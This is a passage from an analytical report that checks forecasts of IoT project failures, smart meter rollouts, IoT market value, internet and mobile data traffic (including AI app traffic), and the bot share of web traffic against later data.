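Cisco (2017) announced in May that "close to three-fourths" of IoT projects were failing. It had surveyed 1,845 managers in the United States, Britain and India, all involved in directing at least one IoT project. They reported that 60% of projects stalled at the proof of concept, the small trial before a full deployment, and that a third of completed projects were not a success. They also reported that 26% of companies had had a project they considered a complete success.

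The headline seems to come from subtracting that 26% from 100%. But the 26% is a share of companies, not projects, and a project can fall short of complete success without failing. Rowan Trollope, who ran Cisco's IoT business, interpreted the number differently in a Cisco blog post. He wrote that 40% of projects survived the proof of concept and that business leaders deemed only 26% of those successful, which would be about 10% of all projects. If two thirds of the surviving 40% succeeded, as the press release's other figures suggest, the share would be 27%. So the same survey supports success rates that differ by a factor of more than two. The post also introduced a Cisco product meant to solve the problem.

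Among the IT managers surveyed, 35% called their projects a complete success, compared with 15% of business managers. Later writers left out such details. Deloitte repeated that close to three quarters of projects were failing, and Eseye, as quoted by Security Buyer, changed this to "more than 75% of IoT deployments fail".

Cisco opened its announcement of these failures by quoting IDC's prediction that more than 82 billion IoT devices would be in use in 2025, almost four times the actual number.

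For Microsoft's larger survey, *IoT Signals* (2019), the research agency Hypothesis Group questioned 3,233 managers and developers online in March and April 2019. They worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, China and Japan. Respondents had to know about the IoT and have a say in decisions about it, so the finding that 85% were adopting it does not describe companies in general.

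Microsoft asked adopters what share of their projects had failed in the trial stage, and 2,181 of the 2,745 adopters answered. On average, they estimated that about a third had failed, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's other results. Companies with too few skilled workers reported a failure rate of 30%, and those with enough reported 25%. For the overall rate to be a third, the remaining companies, about 35% of the sample, would have had to report well over 40%. An overall rate nearer 30% seems more likely. VentureBeat also misreported the result, saying that 30% of respondents, rather than 30% of projects, had failed.

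Two years later, Microsoft's *IoT Signals* (2021) put the failure rate at 35%, up from 30% in 2020, though some of the rise may have come from adding five countries to the sample. Only 25% of projects were in use, the same as a year earlier. The rest were still at the learning, trial or purchase stage, so the figure does not mean that three quarters fail. The share in use is oddly low. Projects took about a year to reach use, so if they then ran for several years, those in use should soon have outnumbered those in preparation. Respondents may have stopped counting an installation as a project once it was running, or new projects may have been starting very quickly.

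Other surveys gave even more varied results. McGill's *Preparing the Ground to Win* cites a 2020 Beecham Research report in which only 12% of projects succeeded. In Microsoft's 2021 survey, however, 96% of adopters said they were satisfied with the IoT. None of these companies drew a random sample of projects or checked the answers against company records, so the failure rates they reported are too unreliable to use in a forecast.

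Surveys by Cisco, Microsoft and McKinsey all found that many IoT projects stall between a trial and a full deployment. Chui and colleagues reported that 70% of manufacturers had been unable to get beyond pilots. In both of Microsoft's surveys, adopters most often cited the high cost of scaling up as the reason (32%), and about a quarter said that their pilots had not shown a clear return. In 2019, 97% of companies were worried about security, but only 19% gave it as a reason for not using the IoT more.

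### Smart electricity meters

Smart meters should have been among the easiest devices to forecast. Every customer already has a meter, the number of customers hardly changes, and a utility can read a connected meter without sending anyone to the house. In 2009 the European Union also set a legal target for at least 80% of electricity customers to have smart meters by 2020 in each country that judged the benefits to outweigh the costs.

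About 63% of electricity customers in the EU, Norway, Switzerland and Britain had smart meters at the end of 2024, according to the research firm Berg Insight. Industrial News' *Europe's smart electricity meters penetration approaching two-thirds* reports that this was more than 195 million meters and that the number was growing by just under 6% a year. If it grew at that rate from 2020, about half of customers had smart meters that year, and the 80% target for 2020 was about 1.6 times the outcome. Berg Insight expects the region to reach 80% in 2029, nine years late.

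By this estimate, the region was roughly 95 million electricity meters short of 80% in 2020. Hatton puts the EU's shortfall at 200 million devices, perhaps because he also counts gas meters. For the 2029 forecast, Industrial News mistakenly adds nearly 90 million new meters to the existing 195 million and gets 285 million, which would be about 92% of today's customers, not 80%. Many of the new meters will replace older smart meters in countries such as Italy, Spain and Sweden, so not all of them will add to the number in use.

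Smart meter coverage differs greatly between EU countries. ACER (2025), the EU agency for energy regulators, reported that half of the member states had reached 80%, while seven were below 20% or had provided no data. In 2024, 97% of households in Slovenia had a smart meter, compared with 34% in neighbouring Croatia, and 11% of all customers in Hungary had one, according to ACER's *Smart meter roll-out across Southeast Europe*. Low income cannot be the main reason for low coverage, because Germany was also among the ten countries below 30% in the regulators' 2024 report, as Enlit noted.

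Utilities in all these countries could buy much the same technology, so most of the gap is probably due to national decisions about whether to require the meters and how to pay for them. A legal requirement gives a utility a reason to connect its customers and often a way to recover the cost, but a target that countries could opt out of had this effect in only some of them. Hatton estimates that delays to the EU's rules on automatic emergency calls from cars also left a shortfall of up to 100 million devices. In China, by contrast, state-backed deployments of connected meters helped cellular connections exceed Ericsson's 2017 forecast.

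The European Commission now plans binding targets. A draft obtained by Politico would require every member state to reach 50% by 2030 and 65% by 2033, although the figures were provisional (Schmidtgen and Giordano, 2026, *Document*). The 2033 target is lower than the one for 2020, but it would bind countries that could avoid the earlier target. *From measurement to grid intelligence*, by the meter makers' association ESMIG, calls for at least 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2032.

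Even a working smart meter may change little for the customer. One of its main benefits is that it lets suppliers charge less when power is plentiful, but ACER's *Rewarding flexibility* (2025) found that 59% of EU consumers were still on flat or regulated offers. It estimated that contracts with changing prices could save a household up to €270 a year. A household with a smart meter and a flat price counts as a connection but gets none of that saving.

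### Value, spending and revenue

Forecasts of what the IoT would be worth are hard to compare because they can measure operators' revenue, customers' spending or economic value, which differ widely even for a single device such as a utility meter. Outside China, utilities had 240 million wireless connections in 2025, which earned network operators $350 million, according to Saunders, or about $1.50 a year for each connection. The utility spends much more than this on the meter, its installation and the software behind it. The economic value includes the household's savings, which may be up to €270.

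| Source and quantity | Period | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco: profit created or moved between companies | 2013–2022, total | $14.4 trillion | none |
| IDC in 2013: market revenue | 2020 | $8.9 trillion | $1.7 trillion (IDC's 2015 forecast) |
| IDC in 2015: market revenue | 2020 | $1.7 trillion | $1.29 trillion (IDC's 2017 forecast) |
| McKinsey in 2015: economic value | 2020 | $1.1–3.6 trillion | $0.74–1.6 trillion |
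| McKinsey in 2015: economic value | 2025 | $3.9–11.1 trillion | $2.8–6.3 trillion (its 2021 forecast) |
| IoT Analytics: enterprise market | 2025 | – | $324 billion |
| Analysys Mason: connectivity revenue | 2025 | – | almost $17 billion |

Cisco's $14.4 trillion figure is the hardest to check. Bradley, Barbier and Handler, in *Embracing the Internet of Everything To Capture Your Share of $14.4 Trillion*, defined it as the higher revenues and lower costs that would be created, or would move between companies and industries, from 2013 to 2022. Slides by Cisco (2013) describe it as a ten-year net present value, meaning that later gains count for less, and it covers only private companies. In its answers to common questions, Cisco wrote that it could raise the world's corporate profits by about 21%. But Cisco also wrote that it included benefits shifting from one competitor to another. Profit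 that moves between companies does not raise the world's total, so the two statements cannot both be true of the whole $14.4 trillion.

Cisco seems to have based its optimism on the number of objects still offline. According to a summary of *Embracing the Internet of Everything To Capture Your Share of $14.4 Trillion*, Cisco estimated that 99.4% of the world's 1.5 trillion physical objects were unconnected and saw "vast potential" in this. About 31 billion devices, including phones and computers, were connected by the end of 2025, which left roughly 98% of the 1.5 trillion objects unconnected.

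McKinsey estimated that the IoT produced $0.74 to $1.6 trillion of value in 2020. If that value grew by 15% a year, the total for 2013 to 2022 would be roughly $6 to $12 trillion, including benefits to consumers and public bodies, which Cisco left out. Cisco's forecast therefore looks too high as an estimate of new profit, but nobody has measured how much profit moved between companies.

IDC made a narrower forecast, of what sellers would receive. In 2013 it expected $8.9 trillion in 2020, but in 2015 it cut this to $1.7 trillion, according to THE Journal's *Internet of Things Heading Toward $1.7 Trillion by 2020* (2015). The new forecast started from $656 billion in 2014 and assumed growth of 16.9% a year, according to IoT Business News' *Explosive Internet of Things Spending to Reach $1.7 Trillion in 2020*. In January 2017 IDC lowered the figure again, to as much as $1.29 trillion, according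 to Optics & Photonics News' *IoT Market Pegged at US$1.29 Trillion by 2020*.

IDC had barely changed its growth forecast, now 15.6% a year from 2015. Working backwards at that rate from the $1.29 trillion forecast gives about $625 billion for 2015, less than IDC had previously reported for 2014. This lower starting point accounts for nearly four fifths of the 2017 cut on a logarithmic scale. IDC had either overestimated the existing market or narrowed its definition. Most of the problem with Cisco's device forecast was also in its count of existing devices.

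IDC's $1.7 trillion forecast cannot be scored without a later figure from IDC. It is at least five times the $324 billion that Salivio gives for the enterprise market in 2025, using figures from IoT Analytics, but the two firms must be counting different things. The $324 billion is less than half of what IDC thought the market was worth in 2014, and the market has grown since then. One difference is that IoT Analytics' figure leaves out consumers.

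McKinsey is the only one of the three to have published a review of its own forecast. It estimates economic value by multiplying the share of potential users who adopt each application by its effect on their costs or revenue and by the size of the activity. The total includes benefits to consumers that do not appear in GDP. Chui and colleagues give a range of $740 billion to $1.6 trillion for the value captured in 2020, compared with the 2015 range of $1.1 to $3.6 trillion. When they give a single figure, it is $1.6 trillion in one passage and $1.3 trillion in another. The 2015 estimates appear to have been about 1.5 times too high at the bottom of the range and 2.3 times too high at the top. Since the later figures also rely on expert judgement, they are a weaker check than a count of devices or sales.

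The review attributes 75% of the cut in the highest estimate for 2025 to slower adoption and 25% to smaller benefits from each application. Companies that used the technology benefited nearly as much as McKinsey had hoped, but far fewer used it than expected. This supports the view that McKinsey expected the value too soon. On its revised figures, the value expected for 2025 would arrive two and a half to four years late. But those figures require value to grow by about 30% a year from 2020 to 2025, while the number of IoT devices grew by 13%. Unless each device became far more valuable, the delay will be longer. Marketing material often left out the lower end of McKinsey's range. Microsoft's *16 Stunning Statistics that Forecast the Future of the Internet of Things* gives only the top figure, "more than $11 trillion a year".

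Network operators earned the least. In 2025 they earned $17 billion from more than 4 billion connections, or about $4 per connection. China had two thirds of the connections but provided a third of the revenue, so a connection there earned about $2, compared with $8 elsewhere. Connected cars, which use much more data than meters, earned roughly $14 each outside China. Revenue per connection outside China fell by 7% a year from 2020 to 2024, or by a quarter in all. An operator that had forecast the number of connections correctly but assumed constant revenue per connection would have overestimated its 2024 revenue by a third.

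## Forecasts of how much data networks and machines would carry

Traffic should be easier to forecast than the number of connected devices, because operators can measure data as it passes through their networks. Around 2000, however, most operators kept their measurements private, and much of the industry believed traffic was growing about twelvefold a year when it was about doubling.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

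By 2000 executives, journalists and former officials were repeating the claim that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that this proved the US supply of optical fibre could not keep up with demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* quotes the head of London's internet exchange as saying that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". *off-topic*, a 2010 post to the NANOG mailing list for network operators, links the 100-day version of the claim to the internet provider UUNet and its owner, WorldCom.

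Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, looked for evidence and found much slower growth. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), they estimated that traffic on the public internet was roughly doubling every year.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.5, in a year. After three years, it would be nearly 2,000 times its starting level, compared with 8 times if it doubled once a year. A carrier that built for three years of the faster growth would have nearly 250 times the capacity it needed if traffic grew at the slower rate.

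The claim had been roughly true for a short time. The table uses estimates from Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, of traffic on US backbones, the internet's main long-distance links.

| December | Traffic (terabytes a month) | Annual growth factor since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 1.8–2.3 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | about 2 |

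In 1995 and 1996 internet traffic doubled about every 112 days. Growth then returned to its earlier rate, but people kept quoting the faster one. The US National Science Foundation had funded the internet backbone until the end of 1994 and monitored it closely. Commercial operators then took over, and CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic, wrote that there had been no real data since 1995.

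The later estimates are uncertain. Odlyzko used "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year and acknowledged that much of the evidence was circumstantial. The consultancy RHK estimated growth of 200% a year, but even that is a factor of 3, far below a factor of 12.5.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error, even without better data. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, US backbones would have carried about 240 exabytes (EB) a month by the end of 2000. That is slightly more than all the world's mobile networks carry today. Even with 500 million internet users, a generous estimate, it would have been 1.5 megabits per second (Mbps) per user around the clock. Most users then had modems with a top speed of 0.028 Mbps, and they were usually online for less than an hour a day.

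### The fibre that followed

The claim encouraged investors to pay for far more capacity than traffic required, because a company with fibre to sell could expect almost unlimited revenue if demand was outrunning supply. Odlyzko wrote that the claim had "surely helped inflate" the bubble in optical networking stocks and might have fed the wider technology bubble. In *Internet growth myths*, he concluded that there was a fibre glut that traffic would take a long time to absorb. If a carrier had built 250 times the capacity it needed, traffic that doubled every year would have taken eight years to fill it.

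Some spare capacity was useful, because users wanted quick responses, which are easier to provide on a link that is mostly idle. Traffic from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while the capacity of the link grew by 165% a year. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of this link at the end of 1998, after it had become badly congested, traffic rose faster only briefly, which gives little support to the idea that new capacity creates its own demand.

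Odlyzko and Coffman also proposed that data traffic naturally grows by about 100% a year, as a kind of Moore's law. But by 2008 Odlyzko estimated growth of only 50–60% a year, according to CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* (2008). The article criticizes his estimate for using only public data when more and more traffic was moving to private connections between networks. The research firm Nemertes, which had some data on those connections, estimated 50–100%.

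Later figures from Cisco (2018) also show a slowdown. They put world internet traffic at 100 gigabytes (GB) per second in 2002, 2,000 in 2007 and 46,600 in 2017, so it grew 82% a year over the first five years and 37% a year over the next ten. A forecaster who had correctly measured annual doubling in 2002 and extended it to 2017 would have predicted 70 times as much traffic as Cisco reported for that year.

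### How Cisco's traffic index worked

Cisco built its forecasts from estimates of what people do online. Its Visual Networking Index, which it updated every year, started with the number of internet users and estimated how many used each application, for how many minutes and at what data rate:

traffic = users × minutes per user × data per minute

If a billion people each watched an hour of high-definition video a day at 5 Mbps, each would download 2.25 GB a day, or about 68 GB in a 30-day month. Together they would generate about 68 EB a month, more than half of the 122 EB a month that Cisco estimated for all traffic on internet-type (IP) networks in 2017.

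Cisco took much of its data on users and subscriptions from analyst firms and regulators. It also made sure that its figure for minutes of internet video fitted within the total time people spent watching video, including broadcast television. Forecasts of connected devices have no similar limit, because nobody knows how many objects a person could own.

Cisco's estimate of the data rate depended more on judgement. Cisco assumed that the rate would rise at about the same pace as broadband speeds, then subtracted 7% a year for better video compression. It cited only "anecdotal evidence" that people use more data when their connections get faster, and said the effect could take from a few months to several years. Because Cisco multiplied its inputs, small errors could compound. If the number of viewers, the minutes and the data rate were each 20% too high, the forecast would be 73% too high.

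As a last step, Cisco compared its results with data that network operators shared privately. Outsiders could not repeat this check.

### How accurate Cisco's forecasts were

Cisco's forecasts of total traffic were, if anything, too low, judged by its own later figures. Cisco (2015) forecast 2 zettabytes for 2019, or about 167 exabytes (EB) a month, which was 83% of the 201 EB a month given in its 2018 edition. Cisco (2017) forecast 3.3 zettabytes for 2021, which was 86% of the figure in the 2018 edition. Between its 2015 and 2018 editions, Cisco raised its forecast of annual growth from 23% to 26%.

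These ratios compare forecasts with newer forecasts because Cisco does not seem to have published measured totals for 2019 or 2021. In February 2020 a researcher asked for the actual 2018 and 2019 figures on Cisco's public forum, and the thread contains no answer (Cisco Community, 2019). The index's successor covers users, devices, connections, network performance and application requirements, according to Cisco (2020), but does not list traffic volume among its projections.

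Mobile traffic is easier to check, because Ericsson measures it separately. Cisco's 2018 edition forecast 28.6 EB a month for 2019 and 77.5 EB for 2022. Ericsson's *Mobile traffic update* (2026) shows just over 30 EB a month in the second quarter of 2019, including fixed wireless access (FWA), so Cisco's one-year forecast was close.

Mobile traffic in 2022 has to be estimated from counts for other years. ComCom's *Mobile data traffic* (2025), a page by the Swiss telecommunications regulator based on Ericsson's data, gives about 164 EB for the end of 2024. If growth slowed steadily between the two dates, networks carried roughly 90 to 105 EB a month in 2022. FWA made up 28% of the total in 2025 and probably somewhat less in 2022, which leaves about 70 to 85 EB of other mobile traffic. Cisco's forecast falls in the middle of that range. Its 2016 forecast of connected devices, made about as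 far ahead, was 1.2 times the later count.

Cisco (2016) also reviewed its own record, and wrote that in each of the previous five years its initial projections had been "within 10%" of the reported estimates for 2015. In the same post, it lowered its estimate of US mobile traffic in 2014 to match an annual survey of operators by their trade association, CTIA. Its starting count had been 531 petabytes a month, 1.65 times the revised figure of 322.

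The claim and the correction cannot both be right for the United States. Cisco expected US traffic to grow by 56% in 2015, which would take the corrected 2014 figure to about 502 petabytes, still less than its old 2014 estimate of 531 petabytes. A projection starting from that old estimate could have come within 10% of 502 petabytes only if it assumed growth of less than 4%, and Cisco expected far more. The claim may refer to world traffic, but the post does not say so.

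Cisco wrote that the correction barely changed its growth curve. That may be true of the growth rates, but applying the same rates to the lower count reduces every later forecast by 39%. US network planners, and regulators deciding how much radio spectrum to release, needed to know the level of traffic as well as its growth rate.

Cisco's world figures needed smaller corrections. Cisco first put mobile traffic in 2016 at 7.2 EB a month and later at 6.7 EB, 7% less. An employee explained on the forum that the first year of every forecast was an estimate, which the company corrected a year later using data from operators and regulators. But readers who compared two editions could mistake a correction for a change in traffic. Old editions were also not always available. Disruptive Wireless (2013), a blog by a critic of the forecasts, noted that Cisco had removed its 2011–2016 mobile forecast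 from its website while leaving the previous edition up.

### Half the connections, a twentieth of the data

Cisco expected machine-to-machine connections to rise from 33% of all connections in 2018 to 50% in 2023. *The Explosive Growth of M2M Traffic*, a post on POTs and PANs, a telecommunications consultant's blog, took this to mean that machines would generate just over half of all web traffic.

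Cisco's previous report, for 2017–2022, shows how large that mistake was. It gives both shares:

| | 2017 | 2022 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| M2M share of connections | 34% | 51% |
| M2M share of traffic | 3% | 6% |
| Traffic per M2M connection (GB a month) | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Traffic per other connection (GB a month) | 10 | 27 |

The last two rows follow from Cisco's totals for traffic and connections. In both years, the average phone, computer or television generated about 16 times as much traffic as the average connected machine. Using machines' share of connections as their share of traffic therefore gave a figure about eight times too high.

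The average for machines also combines devices that send very different amounts of data. An electricity meter that sends one kilobyte every 15 minutes would send less than 3 MB a month. By Cisco's estimate, a security camera that uploads high-definition video continuously can generate up to 300 GB a month. That is about as much as 100,000 of these meters would send.

A forecaster could therefore predict the number of connected machines correctly but be badly wrong about their traffic. Cisco expected M2M traffic to grow sevenfold in five years while connections grew 2.4-fold, mainly because more machines would send video. Connecting ten million water meters adds many devices but hardly any traffic, whereas a small increase in the number of cameras can make traffic grow quickly.

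### Slower growth on mobile networks

Ericsson's early traffic forecasts were too low. In 2011, when laptops still generated most mobile data, the company underestimated smartphones and 4G, so its forecast of phone traffic was too low, as it acknowledged ten years later. Its November 2015 forecast for 2021 got the number of smartphones right but still underestimated traffic.

Some of the surprises came from pricing changes that a forecast based on the number of phones and the speed of networks would have missed. In 2015 a large US operator stopped counting some popular video services towards its customers' data limits, and competitors followed. Two years later a new operator in India attracted huge numbers of customers with cheap 4G. In 2018 competition in China helped raise annual growth in world mobile traffic to around 90%.

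Growth then slowed. It was just under 70% in the third quarter of 2019, around 50% in 2020 and below 20% in early 2025, according to IEEE Techblog. Ericsson's 2019 forecast of mobile traffic in 2025, excluding fixed wireless access (FWA), was off by 10%. Nearly all of the error was in data use per phone, which Ericsson expected to reach 24 GB a month but reached only 22 GB. The company said some of the new devices and data-heavy services it had counted on, such as augmented reality, had not arrived or spread as expected.

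FWA partly made up for this, so the forecast for all traffic was closer. FWA connections reached 185 million in 2025, compared with the forecast 160 million, although each carried about 7% less data than the forecast implied.

In 2026 growth has been a little faster again. TelecomLead's *Ericsson Mobility Report 2026* (2026) reported that traffic grew by 22% in the year to the first quarter, well above expectations, mostly because of India and North America. Ericsson (2026) put growth at 22% again in the third quarter, when networks carried 229 EB a month. Monthly traffic had risen by about 41 EB in a year, which is more than networks carried each month in mid-2019. Even when percentage growth slows, operators may therefore have to add more capacity each year than before.

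Ericsson now forecasts 582 EB a month for 2032, 2.4 times the 2026 level, or growth of about 16% a year. If growth stayed at 22%, traffic would reach about 800 EB a month and the forecast would be 27% too low. Ericsson expects FWA traffic to nearly triple and other mobile traffic to grow 2.2-fold.

### AI traffic so far

Ericsson found that generative AI apps' share of mobile data on one operator's network rose from 0.06% to 0.31% in 18 months. Its latest measurement covered 29 apps during one week in September and October 2026, and ChatGPT accounted for about 70% of the AI traffic.

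At this rate, AI's share of mobile data triples every year. If that continued, AI would account for all mobile data by early 2032. This extrapolation repeats the mistake behind the 100-day claim, which assumed that the growth rate of something new and very small would last. Ericsson warns against assuming even that other operators have seen the same increase.

Its scenarios for 2031 assume a much slower rise. In both, world mobile traffic roughly doubles from 2025, and AI accounts for 8% of the increase in the medium scenario and 20% in the high one. AI would then make up about 4% or 10% of all mobile traffic in 2031. If the measured operator is typical, AI's share would have to grow by about two thirds a year to reach 4%, or double every year to reach 10%.

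Ericsson is more concerned about uplink traffic, the data that phones send. About 10% of ordinary mobile traffic is uplink, but 30% of the AI traffic on the measured network was, presumably because users upload photos, voice and documents. AI therefore accounted for about 0.9% of uplink data, three times its share of total traffic.

Computer Weekly's *Uplink traffic gains momentum as 5G subscriptions top three billion* (2026) reported that, in Ericsson's scenarios, additional AI traffic could make uplink traffic at least three times higher in 2031 than in 2025, with a fivefold increase in the high scenario. *Ericsson sees six-fold jump in uplink demand* (Blackman, 2026) reported that by October the company was forecasting a sixfold rise.

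AI can account for only part of these increases. If total traffic in 2025 is 100 units, 10 of them uplink, then uplink traffic rises by 20 units in the medium scenario and 40 in the high scenario. AI adds 8 and 20 units respectively, counting both uplink and downlink. Even if all the AI traffic were uplink, it would make up 40% of the uplink increase in the medium scenario and 50% in the high scenario. The rest would have to come from other uses, such as video calls, cloud storage and sharing videos, which are already the main causes of uplink growth.

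*The 6G AI uplink panic* (Nandlall, July 2026) argued that the evidence for an AI-driven boom in mobile networks was thin and largely unmeasured. Ericsson's later measurement partly addresses the lack of data, but it covers only one operator and a very small share of traffic. Equipment makers would welcome such a boom, since worldwide sales of radio network equipment fell from $45 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by IEEE Techblog, even though traffic kept growing.

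Measurements of mobile traffic also exclude much of what AI systems send and receive. An AI agent running in a data centre can fetch hundreds of web pages for a phone user, but only the request and the answer need to cross the mobile network. Those fetches can raise bots' share of web requests without adding noticeably to the traffic that Ericsson measures.

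## The share of web traffic that comes from bots

Automated senders overtook people in email more than twenty years before Cloudflare announced that bots had overtaken people on the web. By about 2003 there was more spam than genuine email, as a reader pointed out in a comment on flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. Spam instead rose to more than four fifths of email by the end of the decade, before falling back to around half. Better filters kept most of it out of people's inboxes, so Gates's forecast was much less wrong for the mail people read than for the mail servers handle.

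Bot traffic is harder to measure than spam. Both require deciding what to count, but website owners want some bots, such as search engine crawlers, and many others pass for people.

### How firms tell bots from people

Many bots identify themselves in the user agent, a label that web requests normally carry to identify the program making them. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, uses the name GPTBot. Anyone can copy a label, so Cloudflare counts a bot as verified only if its network address matches its operator or it signs its requests cryptographically.

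The network address is often the best clue for detecting bots that hide. Most malicious bots in Barracuda's *Insights into the growing number of automated attacks* came from data centres, which few people browse from. Firms also look at behaviour, such as how fast a visitor moves between pages and whether it acts like the browser it claims to be. The browser name alone is little help, because bots gave their browser as Chrome in 78.6% of requests in June 2026, more often than people did (68.3%), according to TechnologyChecker.

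A firm can miss a bot or mistake a person for one, and the two errors push the measured share in opposite directions:

measured bot share = true bot share × (1 − miss rate) + true human share × false-alarm rate

If bots make 30% of requests, and a firm misses a fifth of those requests and mistakes a tenth of human requests for bot requests, it will report a bot share of 31% (24% + 7%). This is close to the true share, but the firm has mislabelled 13% of all requests. If it then gets better only at detecting the bot requests it missed, its reported share will rise to as much as 37% without any change in traffic.

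Detection systems often miss bots and often mistake people for bots. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that AI agents operating an ordinary browser often get past filters. It also cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7–15% of real traffic. Nobody has shown that Cloudflare makes mistakes at that rate. But if it mistook 15% of human page requests for bots and missed no bots, its June 2026 figure of 57.5% would correspond to a true share of 50%. Any bots it missed would make the true share higher.

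Changes in classification can also look like changes in traffic. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of all requests on Cloudflare's network jumped by about two percentage points, compared with a rise of about five points in the whole previous year. The share jumped on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker judged that Cloudflare had probably changed what it counts as automated.

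Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reported that DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten automated test visitors to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in. Some of those sites may have detected the bots and chosen to admit them, so the result doesn't show how many sites can detect bots.

### Imperva's counts since 2012

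The longest data series comes from the security company Imperva and from Incapsula, which Imperva absorbed. Bots already made up most of the traffic in the first study in the series, published in March 2012.

| Year | Bot share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 51% | 1,000 sites |
| 2013 | 61.5% | 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites |
| 2014 | about 56% | 15 billion visits to about 20,000 sites |
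| 2015 | 48.5% | 19 billion visits to 35,000 sites |
| 2024 | 51% | traffic that Imperva protects |
| 2025 | 53% | traffic that Imperva protects |

Bots' share of web traffic was only two percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2012. Between those years, the annual reports put it at about 52% in 2016, below 40% in 2018 and 2019, and just under 50% in 2023.

Much of the variation in the early years may have come from changes in method. The 2012 study covered sites with 50,000 to 100,000 visitors a month, according to TechSpot's *Study*. For the next one, Incapsula used twenty times as many sites and waited until it had new features for classifying visitors, as Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013) explains. The ten-point rise between the two studies therefore cannot be read as growth. Incapsula attributed much of the fall in 2014 to the decline of RSS readers,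 programs that check websites for new articles, according to eWeek's *Bad Web Bots Account for One in Three Visitors to Sites*.

The choice of sites matters because bot visits depend less on a site's popularity than human visits do. Imperva's *2014 Bot Traffic Report* (2014) found that bots made up 60–80% of traffic at smaller sites and about half at large ones. The gap was wider in 2015, when bots accounted for 39.7% of visits to sites with more than 100,000 visits a day and 85.4% at the least popular, according to MarketingProfs' *How much web traffic comes from bots*. If the busiest sites supplied 80% of the visits in a sample and the least popular supplied the rest, the overall bot share would be 49%. If the busiest sites supplied only 60%, it would be 58%. That nine-point difference is larger than the fall Incapsula reported between 2014 and 2015, and it could occur even if the bot share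 at every site stayed the same.

MarketingProfs also overstates the recovery in human traffic. It compares the 51.5% human share in 2015 with 31.5% for 2013, a rise of 20 points. Imperva's own figure for 2013 implies a human share of 38.5%, which makes the rise 13 points.

Incapsula's 2016 sample was 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 domains, drawn at random from its network, according to Statista's *Bot traffic distribution 2016, by type* (2017). The figures for the next two years came from Distil Networks, which had different customers and whose annual report Imperva took over when it bought the firm in 2019. Distil's *2015 Bad Bot Landscape Report* (2015) described bot traffic at large sites as "staggering", whereas Incapsula found the highest bot shares at small sites. The bot share fell by about ten points between 2016 and 2017, when the source changed, so at least some of the fall may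 be due to the new source rather than a change in web traffic.

Estimates of the bot share are uncertain and vary widely between firms. Barracuda attributed 64% of traffic in the first half of 2021 to bots, of which 39 percentage points were malicious, while Imperva's figure for that year was about 42%. Both firms sell website protection, and their customers are more likely than other site owners to have a problem with bots, so neither figure describes the web as a whole. Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) gives Imperva's 53% alongside Cloudflare's 57.5%, but the similarity means little because the two figures cover different websites and kinds of request.

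According to Osmonbekov, the French technology group Thales, which owns Imperva, says bot traffic overtook human traffic in 2023. By Incapsula's count, bots had already produced more traffic than humans for at least three years in the early 2010s.

### What Matthew Prince forecast

Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince forecast at the SXSW conference in Austin in March 2026 that AI bot traffic would exceed human traffic by 2027, as reported in El.kz's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. He said a person shopping for a digital camera might visit five websites, but an agent doing the same job "might go to 5,000 sites", as quoted in Slashdot's *Online Bot Traffic Will Exceed Human Traffic By 2027, Cloudflare CEO Says*.

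As a starting point, he said bots had made up about 20% of internet traffic before generative AI, according to Digital Pakistan's *AI bots may overtake human internet traffic by 2027*. This suggests he was counting requests of every kind. On that measure, the bot share had reached around 30% by September 2025, according to a Cloudflare post quoted in FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025). It was 30.7% in the month of the forecast. Anyone extending that trend could reasonably have expected bots to take another year or more to reach half.

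The announcement of 3 June used page requests instead. Figures in reports that week ranged from 57.2% to 57.6% because they came from a live chart. Cloudflare's public chart of bots and people could not show web pages alone until 20 May, two weeks before Prince's post, when Cloudflare (2026) added a filter for content types. The surprise may have come from Prince following one series and then looking at another.

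The press widened the claim further. The Washington Times (2026) reported that bots made up just over 57% of "all Internet traffic", and Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported that machines now generated most requests on the web. NBC News more carefully described the figure as a share of requests to "a selection of websites" that Cloudflare hosts (*Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*, as reposted by intuitivefred888, 2026).

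### Whether bots had already passed people

Cloudflare's own data contradict the claim that bots passed people for the first time in June 2026. For its review of 2025, the company divided page requests among people, AI bots, Googlebot (Google's crawler) and all other bots. It counted Googlebot separately because Google uses it for both search and AI training. In January 2025, the "all other bots" category alone made up half of all page requests, seven percentage points more than people.

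| Date | People | All bots |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% | 57% |
| Early June 2025 | about a third | about two thirds |
| Average for 2025 | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 December 2025 | 47% | 53% |
| Early June 2026 | 42.5% | 57.5% |

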